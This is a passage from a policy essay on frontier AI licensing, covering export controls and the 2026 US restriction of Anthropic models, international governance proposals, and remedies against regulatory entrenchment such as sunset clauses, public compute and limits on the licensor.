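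Export controls explain much less of the gap between the United States and everyone else. Germany, Japan and France could buy as many chips as they liked but still ended up with marginal shares. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) attributes Europe's slow construction of data centres to high energy costs, regulation and a shortage of capital. A country that gained unrestricted access to chips tomorrow would still face high energy costs and a shortage of capital, probably more severely than Germany does.

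Other evidence suggests that controls push targeted countries to find substitutes. Stanford HAI reports that Huawei, the Chinese AI chip maker, accounts for a small but growing share of world computing power. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031, with the United States still holding roughly 69 per cent. Better methods can also make up for missing chips. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Marta Granados Hernández argues that chip controls have achieved less than their supporters hoped because China found other ways to get computing power and train capable models.

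These findings are compatible, because the controls can leave China with far fewer chips than it would otherwise have and also speed up the growth of its chip industry. The size of either effect is uncertain, since nobody can observe how much computing power China would have today if it had been free to buy chips.

Few countries other than China can replace restricted chips with their own. China has Huawei, a large home market and a government willing to pay for inferior chips while they improve. Indonesia and Brazil have no comparable chip industry, so a control that only delays China could stop them altogether.

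One of China's shortcuts was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and it depended on access to American models. According to a paper hosted by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory body, it is almost certain that Chinese laboratories caught up largely through distillation. If so, restricting who can use American models could slow followers in a way that restricting chips did not.

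### What other governments did in June 2026

The Commerce Department made no exception for allies when it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was extending Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU, whose cybersecurity agency had been discussing access with Anthropic, had to open talks with Washington instead.

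Many European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubted that Europe should race to close a gap of a few percentage points and preferred smaller, more efficient models.

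Governments had begun funding their own AI projects before the cut-off. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a package to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, with an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade. It had not confirmed where the money would come from, and only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, counts 46 governments funding some 135 national AI projects, but none of these has yet produced a rival to the leading American or Chinese developers.

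Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance turned European customers against American technology companies. He expects the cut-off to do similar damage and notes that European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed the leaks. If he is right, a leading state that uses its licensing power too freely will eventually weaken its own position. But Europe relied on American technology at least as visibly in 2026 as in 2013, so resentment is a weak sign that customers will leave.

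Some governments responded by moving closer to Washington. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* reports that leaders at the mid-June G7 summit discussed with Commerce Secretary Lutnick a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. Later that month, the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and seven other partners joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

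When Lutnick first eased the controls, his letter exempted "certain trusted partners" (Mayer Brown, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again even after it lifted the controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

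The cut-off did not by itself widen the gap between countries, because Americans lost access to the models too. If the company had been able to check its users' nationality, American businesses would have kept a tool that British and German ones lost.

### Who would set the rules, and for whom

Several people have proposed replacing such improvised decisions with an international system. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's own regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Aviation already works partly this way, since an international body audits how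 well each state supervises its airlines.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes a group of countries that would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and coordinate controls to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The United States and its allies could start the group because they control most of the chip supply chain.

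Altman's US-led forum would include governments and independent technical experts, and he wanted it to discourage unsafe racing between developers and give compliant members access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI described it at the G7 as a space for democratic countries, where agreed standards could be a route to continued access. In February, Altman had warned in New Delhi that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). A forum led by the United States would reduce that danger only if other members could outvote it, and Altman has not said that they could.

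Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. Less naturally aligned countries could join later if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, and wants the benefits of membership and the drawbacks of staying outside to grow steadily. In one passage of his essay he proposes denying the supply chain to everyone outside the coalition, and in another only to adversaries. A neutral country like Indonesia that stayed outside would be denied access under the first proposal but not the second.

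Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by two researchers in Shanghai, describes the plan as an attempt to build a US-centred system while raising costs for Anthropic's smaller competitors. The researchers have an obvious reason to dislike a plan to deny China chips. But Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead, so the dispute is about whether that is a good aim.

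China has proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement by August 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a private meeting said the organization had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. The experts also said China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

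The United Nations included all 193 of its members in the discussion in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. But the dialogue cannot issue licences or distribute chips, and its current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

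| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who may join | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues' certification body | An international organisation | Any country whose regulator passes | Sales of AI-based goods to members, and possibly chips |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Members, starting with the United States and its allies | Countries that accept the commitments | Chips and other inputs that could undermine the rules |
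| Altman's forum | A body led by the United States | Countries and companies that follow the rules | Guaranteed access to the technology |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies, jointly | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | Chips, chipmaking equipment and shared defence |
| China's organisation | Not yet clear | Open to signatories | No announced penalty |
| UN dialogue | Nobody; it only discusses | All UN members | Nothing |

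The proposals with the widest membership have the least to offer or withhold, and those that could change a country's access to chips and models would start with the countries that already have access.

### The case from a country without a frontier developer

A company in Jakarta that wants to train a competitive model needs an American licence to import the chips. It could instead rent them from an American cloud provider, but then either the provider or the US government could end the arrangement. Under a certification system, Indonesia would also need a regulator able to examine frontier models before it had any. This fixed cost would be hardest on small and poor states.

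The delay would matter more if AI speeds up its own development. Amodei thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched by the leader as medieval swordsmen would be by Second World War marines. He offers this as a reason for democracies to lead, but it also gives Indonesia a reason to reject any rule that could keep it three years behind.

Using foreign models would not fully solve the problem. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI attributes the divide between countries to unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. A country that only buys models has little say over which languages they handle well or which dangerous requests they refuse.

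How much Indonesia loses depends on what Winter-Levy calls the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If that gap is small, a company in Jakarta can build a useful product on an open model and skip the licence. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the leading state has the means and a strong reason to restrict access. The claim of lock-in is therefore most serious when the safety case for licensing is also strongest.

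### Would the leaders stay ahead anyway?

Supporters of a treaty can answer that most countries are already far behind without one. Germany, Japan and France fell behind even though they had free access to chips, so restricting chips would take away less than it appears to.

This answer works better for training models than for using them. Without an agreement, anyone can download the weights that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others publish. A treaty that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would end such releases at the frontier, and countries that cannot train their own frontier models would lose the most. The answer also works badly for Malaysia and Brazil, where companies had customers and sites for data centres but now need licences for the chips.

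Without a treaty, the US government decides alone who may buy chips, and it has changed its rules several times since January 2025. A treaty with published criteria could give a middle-tier country fewer chips than free trade would, but a more predictable supply than it has now.

### Would the leaders accept limits too?

A licence could narrow the gap between countries if it also held back the leaders. Suppose the leading country's largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a follower's uses 10²⁵, and both grow fourfold a year. With no limit, the leader stays 100 times ahead. If a treaty caps every country's runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, the follower catches up in about 3.3 years. If the treaty instead freezes each country at its current level, the follower stays 100 times behind while the treaty lasts.

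In this example, the follower can catch up only if it can keep buying chips, so a common ceiling might not help it under today's export controls. The leader could also keep improving its models through better training methods, which a limit on computation does not restrict. Other countries would also have to verify that the leader was obeying the ceiling. SiliconANGLE points out that frontier training happens inside data centres, where outsiders can see much less than inspectors can see of an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

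So far the limits have mostly applied to countries behind the United States. The Diffusion Rule would have capped those countries but not American training runs, which the November rule does not limit either. O'Keefe's and Amodei's plans would both regulate frontier developers in the United States, which might slow them. But Amodei has said that a slowdown need not end the American lead, and a limit designed to preserve that lead would not let other countries catch up.

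### Can a country enforce its right of access?

Most of these plans offer countries access to AI in exchange for following the rules, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology.

The events of June 2026 give limited evidence of how secure access is today. Britain's request for an exemption failed, even though it is one of America's closest allies and was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. Neither Britain nor the EU is reported to have had a legal right it could invoke. Access returned when the Commerce Department chose to restore it.

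Putting the right in a treaty would help, but perhaps not much. The main world trade agreement lets a member break its commitments to protect its essential security interests, and the United States has long held that no panel may review its judgement about those interests. A government that regards frontier models as weapons would probably insist on the same exception in an AI treaty. Even if a tribunal ruled in Indonesia's favour, Indonesia would need something it could withhold until the United States complied.

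A few countries do have leverage over the United States. Taiwan makes the chips, and the Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need. Winter-Levy considers this kind of position valuable in almost every scenario, because it makes the United States reluctant to cut a country off. But American lawmakers have already proposed extending US export restrictions to Dutch and Japanese machines, so the countries with this leverage do not fully control it.

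In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) rejects the strategy for Europe, arguing that tying European industry to American laboratories in return for access would deepen the dependence it is meant to remedy. Her warning applies best to bargains in which Europe offers land, energy and data, because it could not easily take these back once American companies had built on them. It applies less to a supplier of machines, which can at least stop delivering new ones.

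Countries that don't control a bottleneck in the AI supply chain can try to bargain together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group of them can preserve some choice between the two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* reports that Canada is building its own capacity and joining coalitions on particular issues. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) calls for Canada and the EU to adopt a joint charter on technological independence. These are mostly rich countries with something to contribute. For a country with no chip industry, little computing power and no seat in such a group, the most secure access is an open-weight model already running on its own computers, though the country still depends on foreign developers for the next version.

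## Remedies: sunset clauses, open access and limits on the licensor

A legislature that wants to license frontier AI can try to prevent entrenchment through provisions in the law. Size exemptions protect the smallest developers, so other remedies matter most to companies too large to qualify. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, which gives them a chance to correct a regulator that has come to favour incumbents. Cheaper tests and public computing power reduce what a newcomer has to spend, while deadlines limit delay and appeals limit officials' discretion.

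### What can expire

A law with automatic expiry ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Under periodic review, officials must examine the law by a set date, but it stays in force unless the legislature changes it. An individual licence can also expire, so its holder must pass the current tests to keep selling a model.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal regime that would expire automatically after nine years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each part before then. Nine years is long enough for a regulator and an industry to grow close, and for the technology to change completely. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

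If individual licences expired, the law would not permanently favour models approved under easier rules. But expiry does little for newcomers if renewal is a formality. American broadcasters must renew their licences every eight years, and rivals could once apply for the same frequency at renewal. The regulator nearly always sided with the existing station, and Congress abolished these contests in 1996. An AI authority could license any number of developers, so a newcomer would not need someone else's licence to lapse, but each renewal would add a fixed cost for developers.

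### Sunset laws in the American states

Daniels reports in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* that Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976 and that 36 states had adopted one by 1981. Under a typical law, a licensing board closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it after a review. The interval between reviews is usually four to 12 years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015). Congress has used such clauses only occasionally, for example in parts of the Patriot Act, so most of the evidence comes from the states.

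*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) surveyed state officials for Common Cause, a group that had campaigned for sunset laws. States had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies and closed almost one in five. Many of the closed agencies were already inactive. Of 16 agencies that Mississippi scheduled for review in 1980, only one was functioning. Daniels cites totals of 271 closures by 1982 and 325 by January 1989, so the pace fell from about 45 a year to about eight. Florida closed 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones.

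Later reviews also closed few boards. In 11 states that Baugus and Bose examined, mostly between 2005 and 2014, 104 of 505 reviews ended in elimination. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounted for 79 of them. In the other ten states, about 11 per cent of reviews ended in elimination.

States abolished licences even more rarely than they abolished boards. *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (Thornton and Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation, and courts were responsible for two of them. One of the eight was Colorado's licence for egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their quality. Reviewers usually recommended keeping a licence, and when they recommended ending one, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers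 and beauty workers, and the legislature voted each time to continue.

Licence holders had the most to lose, and a third of the states in Stephens's survey heard from no one else about sunset issues. Thornton and Timmons give one reason why abolishing a licence provokes more resistance than creating one. Existing workers are usually exempt from a new licence's requirements, so its effect on wages builds slowly as they retire, whereas abolishing a licence lets competitors in at once. An AI developer that had spent millions meeting licence conditions would have a similar reason to defend them.

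Many states gave up on their sunset laws. Daniels counts 12 that had repealed or suspended them, and Thornton and Timmons put the eventual figure at about half. Reviews took a median of 500 staff hours, and some legislatures scheduled far too many. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours.

Sunset reviews did more good by changing boards than by closing them. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Final Report to the 66th Legislature* records that lawmakers continued 36 agencies, abolished ten, and abolished another eight but transferred their functions. Texas also put members of the public on licensing boards and banned conflicts of interest. According to Stephens, it also loosened rules against advertising and competitive bidding, which directly helps newcomers. In 1983, states reviewing their real estate licences rejected a smaller share of applicants than other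 states did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

One recent estimate is much more favourable. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Ryan Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law was associated with a 27 per cent rise in a state's income per person within ten years. It is hard to believe that laws which mostly reviewed small boards had such a large effect, and Quandt notes that it shrinks when he leaves out poorly matched states. His finding that gains tapered off after about five years fits the record of closures better. He concludes that the threat of expiry has to be credible.

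The state record supports a narrow review of an AI licence, with prescribed questions. The law could require the reviewer to report how long first-time applicants waited, how often the authority refused them, and which requirements had prevented no identifiable harm. The legislature would then have to vote on each recommendation.

### Bargaining over drug-review fees

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their products. The authority to collect these fees expires every five years, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* puts the fees at more than 70 per cent of the agency's budget for human drugs in 2025. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money, then send Congress a letter of agreed commitments. The FDA meets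 separately with patient groups and academics.

Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations* describes some protections in the law. The FDA may spend the fees only on reviewing products, and Congress has to keep providing public money. But the agreed goals include review times, so the industry can negotiate over how its regulator works.

The FDA's current authority to collect fees from drug companies ends on 30 September 2027, and the agency has released a proposed agreement for the following five years, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backs new meetings between companies and the FDA before an application and after a factory inspection, and warns that a lapse in the authority would lengthen reviews. The Chamber credits the fees with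 reducing review times from an average of more than 29 months in 1992 to a median of 12 months for standard applications and eight for urgent ones. Small companies also benefit from faster reviews, so regular bargaining does not have to favour the largest companies.

An AI authority that depended on renewable fees would face a bigger problem, because its fee payers would be today's licence holders. Companies that might apply in three years' time would not take part in the fee negotiations, since some would not exist yet. A legislature could reduce the danger by making the negotiations public, including smaller developers in them and funding the authority mostly from taxes.

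### When expiry removes protection

If the fees drug companies pay the FDA lapsed, the companies would still need approval, but the agency would have less money to review their applications. They therefore want the law renewed. AI developers would have much less to fear from a lapse, because they could release their models without approval if a licensing law expired. The law's supporters might have to weaken it to get it renewed. The side that needs a rule to continue can demand little, as happened when members extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

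A safety law can also lapse without anyone showing that it is unnecessary. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a chemical security programme, and federal inspectors lost the power to check whether high-risk plants were protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists.

Even a careful review can misjudge the danger. Colorado abolished its licence for funeral directors in 1981 after reviews by the state auditor and a sunset committee, and state reviewers later repeatedly advised against restoring it. In 2023 investigators found nearly 190 decaying bodies at a Colorado funeral home, and the state passed a new licensing law the next year. A licence might not have stopped that owner, but a similar mistake about AI could do far more harm.

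A legislature could avoid an all-or-nothing expiry by having the compute threshold rise automatically every two years unless the authority justified keeping it where it was. If officials did nothing, smaller developers would no longer need approval, but developers of the largest models still would.

### An easier route for followers

American drug law makes it easier for companies to sell copies of an approved drug. Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a modern drug generally had to prove again that it was safe and effective, even after the patent had expired. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, known as Hatch-Waxman, ended that requirement. A generic company now has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the bloodstream at about the same rate and to the same extent. The FDA relies on the original company's trials for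 evidence of safety and effectiveness.

In return, original manufacturers could recover up to five years of the patent time they had lost during testing and review. A drug with a new active ingredient also got about five years of protection against other companies relying on its data.

Generics rose from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to about 90 per cent today. State laws that let pharmacists substitute generics, and insurers that favoured them, also contributed to the rise. Some original manufacturers delayed competition by paying generic companies to stay out of the market, but in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals can violate antitrust law. The Act did little to help newcomers compete with the latest drugs, since generics normally have to wait for patents and data protection to end.

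Under an AI licensing scheme, a developer could file a short application if its model had no dangerous abilities beyond those of an approved model. The authority would test only the differences. This would work best for a modified version of an approved open-weight model, because the authority would already know the original. A model trained from scratch would be harder to compare, since two models with the same test scores can fail in different ways, and AI has no equivalent of the blood measurements used to compare a generic drug with the original. Boeing's amended certificate for the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too much on similarity. Five years of protection for leading developers' test data would be far too long in AI.

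### Public computing power and cheaper tests

The cost of training keeps out more companies than any licence does, and public computing power reduces that cost. California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI resources. A group of experts and officials is to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

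A modest cluster would not bring many newcomers to the frontier. With 1,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than nine months, and one of 10²⁶ would take about eight years. But small grants could help companies close to break-even. The smaller developer in the earlier worked example stayed out because it expected to lose $2.5 million, so $3 million of free computing would have let it enter. Officials would have to choose who got the grants, which would give large companies another decision to influence.

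Fee waivers usually cover too little of an applicant's costs. In 2025 the FDA charged $540,783 to review a high-risk device, with discounts for companies with sales of $100 million or less. But the agency estimated that developing the evidence and applying would cost $4.4 million for one laboratory test, about eight times the full fee, according to *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*. Surveys suggest that companies spend much more.

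Free government testing would remove a larger part of the cost. It would also ease the familiarity problem in Carpenter's model of drug approval, because officials would gain direct evidence about an unknown company. ARI wants government examiners to do all the required checks at first. If there were too few examiners, large companies that released models often could fill the queue, so the law could reserve places for first-time applicants.

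### Access to the leaders' models

A licence could also require its holder to give others access to its models. Access for independent researchers would answer part of Howard's complaint that licensing leaves law-abiding experts unable to study the most powerful systems. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to data.

Giving competitors access would do more to limit entrenchment, but its record is mixed. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T's Bell System license its existing patents to American companies for free. Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that innovation building on those patents then rose by 17 per cent, mainly because of young and small companies. Such innovation did not rise in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the market. Access to a leading AI model might likewise produce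 many new applications but few new frontier developers.

An open-access rule for AI could require licensed developers to sell competitors access to their models on ordinary terms. It could also require them to let customers train rival models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. This would help newcomers catch up, but it would also help hostile governments and careless developers.

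Wide access to generic drugs is safe because the original drugs are safe to sell. A dangerous AI model becomes more dangerous as more people get it, so an access rule has to distinguish between resources by how risky they are to share. Sharing computing power, test methods and monitored use of a model carries less risk than sharing weights, which nobody can take back once they are released. Restricting weights to a few approved laboratories would reduce the risk but create a new group of insiders, like the trusted partners of June 2026.

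The law could instead let the authority lift its restrictions on a level of dangerous capability once anyone can download a model that has reached it. Keeping another developer's weights private would then protect the public very little. Newcomers would still be some distance behind the leaders, as generic drug makers are.

### Limits on the licensor

Published criteria most help companies that have never dealt with the regulator. The law could require the authority to publish which dangers it tests for and what result a model needs, and to give written reasons for every refusal. The authority could still keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train on them. The FDA's reviews of new types of medical device became shorter after it published guidelines. When criteria are unpublished, as with the White House's framework, an applicant may have to learn much of what it needs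 to know in private meetings.

The law needs to say what happens when the government misses a deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could then release its model. That protects newcomers from delay, but an understaffed authority could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing. The authority could also rush decisions to meet the deadline. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. For models with serious warning signs, the law could keep the release on hold after the deadline but require the authority to justify the delay to a judge.

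ARI would apply a similar rule to emergency orders. The government could stop a release or withdraw a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If this rule had applied to the order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep it in force. Instead, Anthropic had to wait until the end of the month for officials to reverse their decision.

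Appeals also have to be quick. At the worked example's decay rate, a developer that wins after six months has already lost 26 per cent of its model's value. Large companies can more easily withstand the delay and pay the legal fees, so a panel of technical experts that decided within a few weeks would help newcomers more than a right to sue.

Overseers funded by applicants come to depend on them, even if nobody asks for a favour. ARI would have developers pay private examiners through a fund that the regulator runs, and would cap the share of an examiner's revenue that comes from any one developer. This would weaken the influence of any single company, but not of the industry as a whole. Tax funding would weaken the industry's influence too, but legislatures may provide too little, and an authority without enough staff would be slow. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private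 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that Congress underfunded the bureau that enforces chip export controls, even though both parties supported the controls.

Rules on moving between the regulator and the industry involve a similar trade-off. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. ARI would restrict such moves and rotate examination teams. For private regulators, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry. But much of the expertise is in those companies, and a long ban on returning to them would deter some of the people an authority most needs.

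A regulator responsible only for safety has little reason to notice the companies it keeps out. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency that would encourage competition as well as enforce safety testing. A licensing law could require the regulator to publish waiting times and refusals by company size, and could let antitrust officials comment on each new requirement.

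In 2013 British regulators began letting a new bank start with a restricted licence that allowed it to take only a small amount in deposits while it finished building its systems. Monzo entered this way in 2016 and got its full licence the next year. The change helped newcomers enter, but the largest banks still hold most of the country's current accounts. An AI authority could similarly let a developer serve a limited number of customers during a review.

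### A public agency, private certifiers or the courts

Groups outside the AI industry might also capture a public agency. Ball expects lawyers, doctors, media companies and others threatened by AI to lobby it, for instance for a rule that a licensed professional must check a model's work. Such a rule would protect those professions from AI, and might burden OpenAI as much as a start-up.

Politicians can also put pressure on a licensing agency. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An agency could therefore be independent of Google and Anthropic and still favour whichever company the president preferred. That risk makes published criteria and quick appeals more important.

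Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license several private regulators and let companies choose among them. In Ball's adaptation, a developer could volunteer for certification and yearly audits by a private body. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of its model could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer without a certificate could still release its model, so the plan would exclude fewer newcomers than mandatory licensing would. A certifier might specialise in open-weight models.

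Certifiers need customers, however, and the easiest way to attract them may be to set lower standards. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many with top ratings later failed. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from all its clients, so careful developers would avoid a lax certifier. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the same certifier, the government might hesitate to revoke its licence and expose all three to lawsuits at once.

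ARI rejects legal immunity for developers and would have the government assign one of each developer's two certifiers once there are enough good certifiers. Gadinis uses accounting as an example. The international accounting standards board began in 1973 as a professional club and separated from the industry in 2001, after American regulators had refused to recognise its rules. A foundation that its members do not control now pays their salaries. This history suggests that private standard-setters can become independent if a public authority insists on it. Ramzanali and Lenhart similarly argue that FINRA works only because federal law and a federal agency back it.

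If governments relied on liability alone, nobody would have to approve a release, so there would be no licensor to capture. Companies would instead lobby legislatures for limits on damages and hire better lawyers than the people suing them. Ball notes that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches victims. But he observes that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, which would put more of the burden on leading companies than on start-ups.

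Liability law could put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Courts usually ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a company that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions than one that releases them. Ball therefore expects open developers to be liable almost regardless of how careful they are. They would also need insurance, and insurers could become unofficial licensors by refusing to cover them. In the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left some American vaccine makers and day-care centres unable to find affordable insurance.

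Liability is probably the least entrenching choice for ordinary harms, such as a model giving a business bad advice. It is a poor way to prevent a biological attack, because the damage could exceed what a developer could pay. Private certification is also a poor way to prevent one if developers can ignore the certifier. The case for a public licence is strongest for the few dangers this severe.

### One application

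Suppose a company with 150 employees wants to publish the weights of a new model. It has a training budget of $100 million, enough for roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, so it just meets both thresholds in ARI's plan. It expects to earn $130 million by running the model for businesses and adapting it to their needs. It has never applied for a licence.

The company can qualify only if the licence does not require developers to be able to withdraw a model.

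Even then, a badly run system could keep the company out. Suppose secret criteria leave it with an 80 per cent chance of approval, the decision takes six months and compliance costs $20 million. The table adds one remedy at a time and applies the earlier entry condition. The remedies' effects are invented.

| Remedy added | Assumed effect | Expected profit, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | −43.0 |
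| Published criteria | Chance of approval rises to 95% | −28.5 |
| One-month deadline | Wait falls from six months to one | −2.5 |
| Free government testing | Compliance cost falls to $12 million | 5.5 |
| Use of evidence from an approved model | Compliance cost falls to $8 million | 9.5 |
| Public computing grant | Training cost falls by $5 million | 14.5 |

The deadline helps most, and the government needs only enough staff to meet it. With every remedy in place, the company enters the market but still expects less than half of the $30 million it would have made if no licence were required.

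The procedure could follow *Certified Safe*, in which the regulator and the developer agree on the requirements and experiments while the model is training. The developer would therefore know, before applying, what it had to prove. Government testers would remove the safeguards and check whether the model gave more help with weapons or cyberattacks than models anyone could already download. If the model did not, the developer would get its licence within a month and publish the weights.

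If the model gave substantial new help with a biological weapon, the authority should refuse the licence, however small the company is. The authority would have to explain its decision in writing, and the company could appeal to the expert panel. The company could also try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, or apply to offer it as a monitored service to a limited number of customers. These options might not earn back $100 million, and a richer competitor with the same model would find it easier to survive the refusal.

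The refusal should not be permanent. If a foreign developer published weights with the same abilities a year later, the authority would have to reconsider, because its decision would shut the company out of the market without keeping the knowledge from anyone.
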